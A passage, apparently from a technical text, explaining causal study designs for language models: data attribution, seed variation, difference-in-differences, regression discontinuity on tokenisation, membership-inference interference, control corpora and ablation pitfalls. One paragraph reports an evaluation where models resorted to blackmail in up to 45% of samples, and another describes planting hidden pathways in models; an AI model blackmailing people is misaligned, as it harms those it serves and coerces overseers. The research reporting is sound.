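The number of units in a training run depends on the outcome being measured. If the developers of a CV screener suspect that a charity's newsletter in the training data taught it to reward volunteering, the outcome is the finished model's behaviour. The unit is then a whole training run, and each run gives one observation. If the developers ask only whether the model memorised the newsletter, the unit is a document, and one run contains millions of them. Most designs that avoid retraining answer only questions whose unit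 is a document.

### Training on random subsets

The ideal experiment trains many models, each on a random subset of the data. If a coin toss decides whether each document is included in each of 400 training runs, about 200 models will train on any given document and about 200 will not. The same 400 runs provide a separate trial for every document, because the tosses are independent.

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman defined memorisation as the causal effect of training on an example on a model's ability to predict that example. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) calls this counterfactual memorisation. If models that trained on a document give its true ending an average probability of 0.62, and models that did not give it 0.50, the effect is 0.12. With 200 models in each group and a standard deviation of 0.3 across models, the standard error is 0.03.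 A simpler test checks whether a model can reproduce the text, which means assuming that it could not have done so without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a cliché.

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, extend the idea to any output. A regression predicts the output f from the training subset S:

f(S) ≈ β₀ + Σ βⱼ × 1[j ∈ S],

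where the last term is 1 if document j is in the subset and 0 if not. For the screener, f could be the change in score when a CV mentions volunteering, and the newsletter's coefficient would estimate its contribution to that change.

Each document's coefficient depends on how often the other documents are included. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model needs only one of them to answer a question correctly. If each is independently included half the time, accuracy is 1 with the first document and 0.5 without it, so its effect is 0.5. If each is included 90% of the time, the effect is only 0.1, and removing the first document from the full dataset has no effect. A researcher who reports "the influence of this document" should therefore state what else was in the training data.

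### What data attribution estimates

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) note in *Train Once, Answer All* that attribution methods traditionally needed tens to thousands of retrained models. Influence functions avoid retraining by using calculus to estimate how a trained model's parameters would differ if one training example had been left out. Lesci and colleagues point out that this approximation assumes that training has converged and that the loss, the error that training minimises, is strictly convex, with a single lowest point. Language models typically meet neither condition.

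Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture. An estimate for one change does not support conclusions about another. They discuss an experiment in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

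The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead suppressed selected tokens and their neighbours during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level. This is good evidence that the intervention worked, but, as Matlin and colleagues point out, it is not good evidence that the explanation behind it was right.

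Attribution can concern either a training recipe or one particular model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that documents seen late in training have more influence. A document that happened to fall in the last batch might strongly affect the finished model but have little effect on average across runs with the data reshuffled. Someone deciding whether to buy a dataset needs the average effect, but investigating a deployed model's misbehaviour requires the effect in that model's own training run.

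### Variation across training seeds

A training seed usually determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two models trained on identical documents with different seeds can behave differently, so the documents may not be the cause of any difference between one treated model and one control model.

Suppose a refusal rate varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points, even if the treatment has no effect. Five runs per arm reduce this to 4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.5 points. Testing each model on 10,000 more prompts would not reduce it further, because the variation is between models.

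Averages over seeds can be misleading too. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, when a model is close to acquiring an ability, different seeds can produce separate clusters of behaviour. If half the runs learn a skill and score 90%, while the rest score 10%, no model scores near the average of 50%. A dataset that raises the share of successful runs to three-quarters increases the average by 20 points, but a developer who trains only once will get a model that scores either 90% or 10%.

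### Randomising documents within one run

A single training run can serve as a trial when the outcome is measured for each document. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the inserted texts, so that texts assigned 0 copies were absent from the training data. As a further control, they trained twin models without the insertions.

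Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself, since people tend to repeat simple and famous passages. Wei and colleagues compared corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models memorised a text less in the larger corpus when the number of copies was the same. A second set of models could forget texts that appeared only in an early phase of training.

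Researchers can also balance the groups before training. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts, with between 1 and 128 repetitions. It balances the groups by how predictable the excerpts were to an earlier model, so that chance can't give the most predictable excerpts the most repetitions.

Sometimes developers have already randomised the data for another reason. The creators of the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets, set aside a random portion for testing, and the rest was used to train Pythia, a family of open research models. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated this split as a trial to test whether giving high-quality sources extra weight had increased memorisation. This matters legally because *The New York Times* alleges that Microsoft gave the newspaper's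 articles extra weight. Wikipedia documents, for example, appeared up to three times in training if they were in the training portion and not at all if they were in the test portion.

For each dataset, they fitted the regression

Yᵢ = α + β₁Dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Yᵢ measures memorisation of document i and Dᵢ is 1 if the document was in the training set. Because chance decided Dᵢ, β₁ is simply the difference between the two groups' means. Across up to 1,000 documents per dataset, the differences for the 6.9-billion-parameter model were small compared with the variation between datasets.

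The experiment compares training on a Wikipedia article up to three times with never training on it. It does not isolate the effect of going from one copy to three, though that effect was probably small if the whole treatment had little effect. The average effect could also be small even if the model can reproduce a few passages word for word, and a copyright court is most likely to care about those passages.

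Randomising documents provides little evidence about the effect of removing an entire dataset. To study that question, the same researchers fitted a regression to just 22 points, one per dataset, relating the model's loss to the number of similar passages in the Pile. They describe the result as correlational and recommend using it to choose which removal experiments to run.

### Difference-in-differences

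A held-out set may be easier or harder than the training data, for instance because developers removed duplicates from only one of them. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, allows for this by comparing changes over time. Lesci and colleagues apply it to saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in training. Their estimate of how much checkpoint c has memorised the texts from training step g is

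τ = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

Ȳ_c(g) is the average log-probability that checkpoint c gives to those texts, g − 1 is the step just before the model trained on them, and ∞ stands for held-out texts. Here is an example with invented averages per token:

| | Before step g | Checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from step g | −2.60 | −2.40 | 0.20 |
| Held-out texts | −2.50 | −2.42 | 0.08 |

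The estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. A comparison at checkpoint c alone would give 0.02, because the held-out texts were easier from the start.

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without training on the texts from step g, their average would have changed by the same amount as the held-out average. This would fail if those texts contained more computer code than the held-out texts and the model was improving faster at code. If their average would have improved by 0.15 anyway, the true effect would be 0.05. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is called no anticipation. This assumption can fail when people act in advance of a new law, but it holds here because a model cannot learn from a batch it has not reached.

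Lesci and colleagues used 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones to study memorisation in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the available checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they grouped all the texts trained on between consecutive checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect of training on a text was stronger earlier in training, but much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, when memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. That fading is consistent with the small differences across the Pile's random split.

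A proposed explanation for why the effects of texts seen late in training last is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Large early updates overwrite what the model learned before, while small late ones leave more of it intact. But the learning rate followed a fixed schedule, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of a text's position in training. Training on the same sequence of data under a different schedule would test the explanation.

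### Regression discontinuity

A third design uses an arbitrary cutoff. Before training, developers choose the model's vocabulary of tokens. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token; otherwise it reads pieces such as "he" and "llo". Simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be confounded, because common words are more likely to be included.

Byte-pair encoding, a popular method, builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. This ranks the candidates, and the developer keeps the first K. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, reasoned that candidates 31,999 and 32,001 should be very similar when K is 32,000. If the average outcome would otherwise change smoothly with rank, a jump at the cutoff must come from inclusion. Their estimand is

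ψ = lim(k→K⁻) E[Y | rank k] − lim(k→K⁺) E[Y | rank k],

which subtracts the average just after the cutoff from the average just before it. Y is the log-probability that the model gives to the word's characters, averaged over contexts. Since few candidates lie exactly at the cutoff, they fitted a line with a jump to about 5,000 candidates around it. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 and settled once there were at least 1,000 on each side.

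In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. The difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) means the probability was e^2.88, or nearly 18, times as high just inside. At 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7.

The developer has to fix the cutoff in advance, because moving it after seeing the results to include a few favoured words would invalidate the comparison. The estimate also applies only near the cutoff, so it provides little evidence about very common words, which any sensible vocabulary would include.

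### Interference between documents

All training documents affect the same parameters, so including one can change how well the model predicts another. If a held-out news story closely resembles one in the training set, the model will predict the held-out story better too, which shrinks the measured effect of training on a story.

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse this problem for methods that guess whether a model trained on a given document. They match three ways of evaluating such methods to three kinds of study:

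| Evaluation | Equivalent study |
|---|---|
| A separate training run for each randomly included document | Randomised trial |
| One run with many randomly included documents | Randomised trial with interference |
| No new run, comparing known training documents with other texts | Observational study with interference |

The single-run design defines a document's effect given whichever other documents happened to be included in that run. Random assignment still makes the difference in means a sensible estimate of the average effect. However, one model produces every outcome, so the observations are not independent and a larger sample may not bring the estimate closer to the truth.

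Their solution is to assume that training is stable. Let α limit how much replacing one training document can change the average loss on new text, and let β limit how much it can change the loss on any other training document. With n test documents, the error is of the order of

1/√n + α√n + β√n.

For 10,000 documents, the first term is 0.01. If α is one in ten million, the second term is 0.00001, which is negligible. But if α is 0.001, the second term is 0.1, and adding more documents makes it larger. Even and colleagues show that β is small for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Large language models often see most documents only once and do not fit them that closely, so this argument does not cover them.

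Without a new training run, confounding is also a problem. A typical test compares Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff with later ones, so a method for identifying training texts can score well by detecting the date. Even and colleagues therefore use each text's wording to estimate the probability π that it was in the training set, and weight the texts outside the set by π / (1 − π). Of these, a text with a probability of 0.8 counts four times, and one with a probability of 0.2 counts a quarter.

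They tested this by fine-tuning a small Pythia model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. When the comparison texts came from Donald Trump's second administration, a simple attack had an AUROC above 0.95. Weighting reduced the AUROC to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden titles. For a 12-billion-parameter model, weighting removed most of the apparent memorisation of scientific papers and code. The method still requires positivity, meaning that every training document must resemble at least some of the comparison texts.

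Researchers can also look for interference directly. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. To check whether the experiments affected each other, they took a partly trained model, briefly trained it on the data for one experiment and measured the outcomes of all ten, then repeated this for the others. They found no significant spillovers. The same method did detect spillovers between benchmarks, where training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points. Brief training could still miss interactions that build up over a full run, and Bordt and Pawelczyk did not consider the method suitable for their experiment on verbatim memorisation.

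### Control corpora

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts, makes whole-corpus experiments practical. The control has to be a model fine-tuned on another corpus, because a model with no extra training differs from the treated one in more than the content of the documents.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied this approach to a question about grammar in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but avoid "donated the library the books". According to the theory of statistical preemption, they learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first in its place. They measured the outcome as the gap in average surprisal (−log₂ of a word's probability) between the unusual and usual forms, which began at about 0.9 bits per word in GPT-2 Small.

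| Fine-tuning corpus | Change in the gap, bits per word |
|---|---|
| Amplified: usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Attenuated: both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Reversed: unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control: balanced data for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

The first three corpora concerned the same ten verbs. Amplifying and attenuating the usual form moved the gap in opposite directions, so extra training on those verbs cannot fully explain the changes. The control makes a general effect of fine-tuning unlikely, although it used different verbs. If "balanced" meant equal numbers of both forms, the control verbs were treated much like the attenuated ones and should have changed too, so the comparison depends on what the control sentences contained.

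Guo and colleagues used the reversed corpus to try to rule out the simpler theory that the model just tracks frequencies. They argue that preemption predicts a larger effect from adding usual forms than from adding unusual ones, and they found one. They acknowledge that this difference could also arise because GPT-2's original training already favoured the usual form, and training on the reversed corpus had to overcome that preference. The experiment therefore shows that the frequencies of the two forms affect the model's preferences, but it gives only weak support to preemption as the reason. The result for the amplified corpus varied little across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but every run started from the same trained model, so this variation doesn't measure how GPT-2 would have responded if its original training had gone differently.

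Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, matched their corpora more closely. They trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents meant to instil concern for animal welfare, mixed with ordinary web text. For the control, they replaced every invented document with ordinary text of the same length in tokens. Both models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

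On a 100-point measure of how strongly replies showed the intended concern, the treated model scored 46 and the control 29. The design rules out the amount of training and the post-training as explanations for the 17-point gap, but the gap could still come from the documents' claims, their subject or their artificial style. A second control corpus of invented documents on another subject would help separate these, much as a placebo edit does for a prompt. The treated model also scored 92% on a school maths test and the control 82%. These are averages over only two seeds, so the difference could be an unintended effect of the documents or chance.

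To avoid repeating post-training for every new corpus, Nutter and colleagues used grafting, which takes the difference between the treated and control models' parameters before post-training and adds it to the post-trained control. The grafted model scored 72, an effect of 43 points instead of 17. In a test of whether a 120-billion-parameter model would resort to blackmail, the fully trained control did so in 45% of samples, the treated model in 32.5% and the grafted model in 0.2%. In both cases, grafting gave the right direction of the effect but greatly exaggerated its size. In the blackmail test, a likely reason is that post-training undid some of what the treated model had learned, whereas the graft was added afterwards and so was unaffected.

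### From small models to large ones

Cost pushes most of these experiments towards small models and small datasets. The largest Hubble corpus had 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, a commercial model from 2024. Several of the studies measured the same effect at more than one size:

| Effect | In smaller models | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memorisation of a text | None at 70 million parameters | Present, and stronger as size increases |
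| Including a word in the vocabulary | 2.88 nats at 57 million | About 1 nat at 850 million |
| Training on benchmark answers | Smaller gain in score | Larger gain, up to 2.7 billion |
| Adding a small share of maths problems | No reasoning ability at 179 million | Ability appears from 546 million |

The direction of an effect is therefore safer to extrapolate than its size, and a null result in a small model is the least safe. Results from several model sizes are much more useful than a result from one. Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern of memorisation in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model predicted the pattern at 12 billion, while the two smallest models predicted it less well. But all of those models were trained on the same data in the same order, and a developer who changes the corpus as well as the model size has to test both changes. In the toxicity experiment, tokens selected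 with the 160-million-parameter model also worked at 1 billion parameters, but both models were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment does not show whether the selection would work on another.

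## Removing a component: what an ablation measures

Testing a component of a trained model takes much less computation than retraining the model without a document. In an ablation, the researcher runs a prompt normally, runs it again with the component's output replaced by an uninformative value, and compares the results. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the use of ablation on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 set the outputs of the 144 heads in a model called BERT to zero, one head at a time, and found that most contributed little.

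When a researcher removes a component from a network, the later layers still need numbers in place of its output. The researcher has to choose those numbers, and the choice determines which effect the ablation estimates.

### What goes in the component's place

Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, and let M_A(x, a) be the model's prediction when a researcher replaces that output with a. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a component's importance by the ablation loss gap,

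Δ = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the normal prediction and L measures how far the ablated prediction is from it. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for L, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. The common types of ablation differ only in the value of a.

| Ablation | Replacement value a | What the component's normal output is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No output |
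| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Its average output |
| Resample | A(X′), where X′ is another prompt drawn at random | Its output on an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | Its output without one feature of the prompt |
| Optimal | The constant a* that makes Δ smallest | The least damaging constant |

Each row is a different estimand, so "we ablated the head" describes a treatment as vaguely as "took paracetamol" does. Two researchers can disagree about a head's importance because they ablated it in different ways.

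Mean ablation also requires choosing which activations to average. Li and Janson average a component's output separately at each position in the prompt, but only their longest prompts reach the last few positions. If only one prompt has a 20th token, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, and replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. To avoid this, they pool the later positions.

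### A component that always outputs 5

Suppose a component outputs h = 5 on every prompt, and the logit of the correct answer is 2h − 8, so it is normally 2. Zero ablation lowers the logit to −8. Mean ablation leaves it at 2, because the mean of a constant is that constant. Resample and optimal ablation also leave it at 2.

Both results are correct. Zero ablation shows that the model relies on the component for a constant, and mean ablation shows that the model gets no information about the prompt from it. The fall of 10 is not evidence that the component detects, say, a question mark, since its output is the same whether or not the prompt contains one.

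Real language models have components like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a handful of activations that are far larger than the rest and vary little relative to their size. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues tested these activations in a wider range of models, replacing them in the layer where they first appear and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

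| Model | Normal perplexity | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In LLaMA-2-7B, zero ablation would rank these activations among the most important parts of the model, while mean ablation would rank them as useless. In Phi-4, the two methods give nearly the same result. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would break, so a researcher can't assume it is safe in one model because it was safe in another.

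Mean ablation can also mislead. Suppose another component's output, h, is 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the rest, and the answer's logit is 2(h − 5)². The logit is 2 for either value, but mean ablation sets h to 5, which the component never outputs, and the logit drops to 0. Resampling would leave it at 2. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the model's output is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error. Language models are highly non-linear, so this justification doesn't generally apply to them.

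### Missing information and false information

An ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion means the model loses what the component normally conveys about the prompt. Spoofing means the replacement value conveys something false or something that conflicts with the rest of the network.

Suppose a model receives two kinds of prompt equally often and relies on one component to tell them apart. It normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. If the component could take a neutral value that left the model undecided, each answer would get a probability of 0.5, and the loss would be 0.64 nats. Resampling inserts the value for the wrong kind of prompt half the time. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.50 nats, so the average loss over all prompts is 2.25 nats. More than two-thirds of that average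 comes from misleading the model rather than depriving it of information.

Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion alone. Li and Janson start with a constant equal to the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent to make the average loss as small as they can. In theory, the best constant can never give a larger loss gap than zero, mean or resample ablation. All three use a replacement that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so their expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since the best constant also carries no information about the prompt, any extra loss from the other methods must come from spoofing.

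They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model must work out whether Mary or John receives a gift. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11% of the gap under zero ablation, 33% of the gap under mean ablation and 18% of the gap under resample ablation. By this measure, most of the importance that the other three methods would assign to a typical component came from the replacement value.

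The choice of ablation method also affected which components looked important. Counterfactual ablation replaced the names in each prompt with random ones. The rank correlation between its importance scores and those of the other methods was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. This favours optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, and Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no canonical measure of importance.

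Optimal ablation also has limits. Some components convey such exact information that no replacement value is neutral. The search for a* may also find a value that activates an otherwise unused mechanism, which would make the component look less important than it is. And the smallest possible loss is the wrong estimand for an engineer who wants to know what happens if a component's output drops to zero.

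### Activations that never occur in normal operation

A long-standing objection to ablation is that it puts the network into a state that never arises in use, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. This objection is strongest for zeroing, because zero may be far from any value the component produces.

Resampling addresses part of this problem because the new value is one that the component really does produce, but that value may not fit with the network's other activations. For example, a head may supply information from a prompt about cooking while the rest of the network is processing one about chemistry. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would not occur naturally. Optimal ablation limits the damage but does not guarantee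 a normal state, since a* need not be a value that the component ever produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that this kind of mixing eventually leaves the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three popular kinds of intervention on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

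An unnatural activation is harmless for many purposes if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. The problem is more serious if the activation triggers a part of the network that is inactive on every natural input, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In the example of the component that always outputs 5, suppose a later unit computes max(0, 3 − h) and the model subtracts the result from the answer's logit. The unit normally outputs 0, but zero ablation makes it output 3. The logit therefore falls to −11 instead of −8, and the extra drop of 3 comes from a unit that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

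A hidden pathway can also make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, then added the average difference between the classes to two B inputs. Both inputs switched to A, as a researcher would have predicted. But one of them got its entire score from a unit that no natural input activates.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention produces the expected answer through a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which interventions depended on them. The obvious warning sign is the distance between the altered activation and the nearest natural ones. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, this distance was poor at identifying those that used a planted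 pathway, with an AUROC that was never above 0.62 and often below 0.5, the score for guessing.

A better test forced later neurons back into the range they occupy in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

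In models without planted pathways, the same test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. This is only limited reassurance, because Liu and Chen also showed that the test misses almost all pathways that work through unnatural combinations. Their interventions copied or shifted activations but never zeroed them, so the low figure may not apply to zero ablation.

How strict a replacement should be also depends on the claim. Calling a component irrelevant to a task implies that any of its usual values would work equally well, and only resampling tests that. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation for such claims and acknowledges that it is a weaker test. In early trials, resampling was a much harder test for the circuits to pass.

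### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Interpreting an ablation this way assumes that the researcher altered the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that altered something else. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads. The layer joins their outputs into one long vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them together. The code zeroed one-twelfth of the vector after this multiplication, when each entry already combined the outputs of all 12 heads.

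Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1, and the mixing step produces their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head before mixing gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after mixing gives (0, 2), which removes the sum of the two heads' outputs and leaves their difference.

Huang ran both versions on a copying task. Each prompt contained four random words, followed by the first three again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang measured each head's effect as the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word when that head was zeroed. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057. The two versions' top five heads did not overlap. Two random sets of five would also have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the misplaced ablation identified the important heads no better than chance.

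The faulty code still produced a ranking, with effects of a plausible size, so nobody could have spotted the mistake from the results alone. Huang guarded against such mistakes with automatic checks on a small network, which confirmed that the correct version changed only the chosen head's numbers and that the network's output returned to normal once the intervention ended.

### When accuracy cannot show an effect

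GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but none of the prompts that asked it to add two numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show that an ablation had made the addition worse, a problem researchers call a floor effect.

The copying task has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Accuracy could fall only if the ablation changed which word the model ranked first. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 0.44. Zeroing one of the heads that Huang eventually selected lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 0.44 to 0.29. If every other word was less likely than that, the model would still answer correctly and accuracy would not change.

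Log-probability shows changes in both situations. On the addition task, its average was −7.44, a probability of roughly 0.0006, which could still rise or fall. Such a change would be harder to interpret, because a model that cannot add may become slightly worse at guessing what an answer looks like, which is not evidence about how it does arithmetic.

### Control heads

Almost any damage to a network may affect its output, so a fall in performance is weak evidence on its own that the ablated component is specifically involved in the behaviour. The normal run of the same prompt serves as the untreated arm of a trial. To measure the effect of damage in general, the researcher also needs to ablate other components that there is no particular reason to think are involved, as the equivalent of a placebo.

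Huang divided the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any effects. Huang used the first half, the discovery set, only to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and held out the other half to measure those effects again. Huang then compared the average effect of the five with two kinds of control. One drew five heads at random from all 144, and the other drew heads from the same layers as the chosen five. Huang repeated each 1,000 times.

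| Heads, ablated one at a time | Average fall in log-probability on held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

None of the 1,000 draws in either control had as large an effect as the selected heads, giving p = 0.001 for both comparisons. Matching by layer matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where any damage can spread through the rest of the network. The layer-matched heads had an average effect of only 0.051, so the selected heads' layers don't explain their effect.

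Huang chose the five heads for their large effects, not at random, so the comparison is less like a randomised trial than it looks. The ranking of all 144 heads was also almost the same in both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974, so the top five were nearly certain to have larger effects than five random heads, whatever the reason. The result rules out chance and layer position as explanations, but these heads could still matter for every task.

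Huang therefore measured task specificity, the fall on copying minus the fall on addition. It was 0.139 nats for the selected heads, which implies that zeroing them also caused a fall of about 0.273 nats on addition. About 8% of random sets had a specificity at least as high (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to report a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, regardless of the result. In that run, the selected heads again beat both controls, but their specificity dropped to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

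In the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the misplaced ablation failed again, with a correlation of 0.001 and no overlap in the top five. The selected heads had an average effect of 0.586, compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for heads from the same layers. This time, they were also clearly specific to copying, at 0.492 nats compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). Task specificity therefore appeared in one of two closely related models, and each result comes from a single split of the prompts.

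Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that mean or resample ablation would have been a natural check. This is a serious omission because the five heads might supply a constant that the model needs for almost everything, like the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B. That would explain the damage to both tasks in GPT-2, and mean ablation could have tested it with little extra work.

### Harder tests for a set of components

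Held-out prompts of the same kind show that an effect is repeatable, but a new kind of prompt is a more demanding test. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using only artificial prompts that contained different numbers of two repeated symbols. They then gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer. If the eight heads had merely suited the wording of the artificial prompts, zeroing them would have been unlikely to lower accuracy this much on the reports.

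Matched controls become impossible when the ablated set is too large, which is a failure of positivity. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies a group of 443 of a model's 1,024 heads. The group includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so too few heads remain in those layers to form a matched set. The best available control shared 222 heads with the group, and ablating it destroyed 90.5% of the behaviour. This result doesn't show whether the group is special, because the control contained half of it.

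Even well-matched random components are the wrong control for a claim about one particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. But with one method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other five tasks' circuits did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

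The circuits overlapped heavily, which accounts for much of this. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. A control that removed random components would make each circuit look important for its own task, even though much of it was equally important for the other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two methods. Li and Subramani repeated the work with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so the use of zero ablation doesn't explain them.

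A component may matter even if removing it has no measured effect, because another component may compensate for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that ablating attention heads one at a time is a poor way to identify these backups in GPT-2 Small, whether the replacement is zero, the mean, a resampled value or random noise.

Even when an ablation damages one task and not others, it doesn't reveal what the component contributes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroed five heads in a Qwen model. This lowered the log-probability of correct answers to questions about adding and subtracting times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family of questions. That difference doesn't establish that the heads select the operation. When Quirke copied the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt,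 the addition answer gained 1.209 nats, but it gained 1.338 from a control activation taken from another subtraction prompt, so there was no sign that the head's activation carried the instruction to add.

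## Transplanting activations: mediation and activation patching

Quirke's last test, which copied a head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, is an example of activation patching. This technique replaces a component's value on one prompt with its value on a second prompt, which ideally differs from the first in one known respect. If a value recorded on a question about Norway makes the model answer "Oslo" to a question about Peru, that value probably carries information about Norway or its capital. The logic comes from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and psychologists use to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate variable.

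### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let M(t) be the value that the mediator takes under treatment t, and let Y(t, m) be the outcome under treatment t when the mediator is m. The three effects are:

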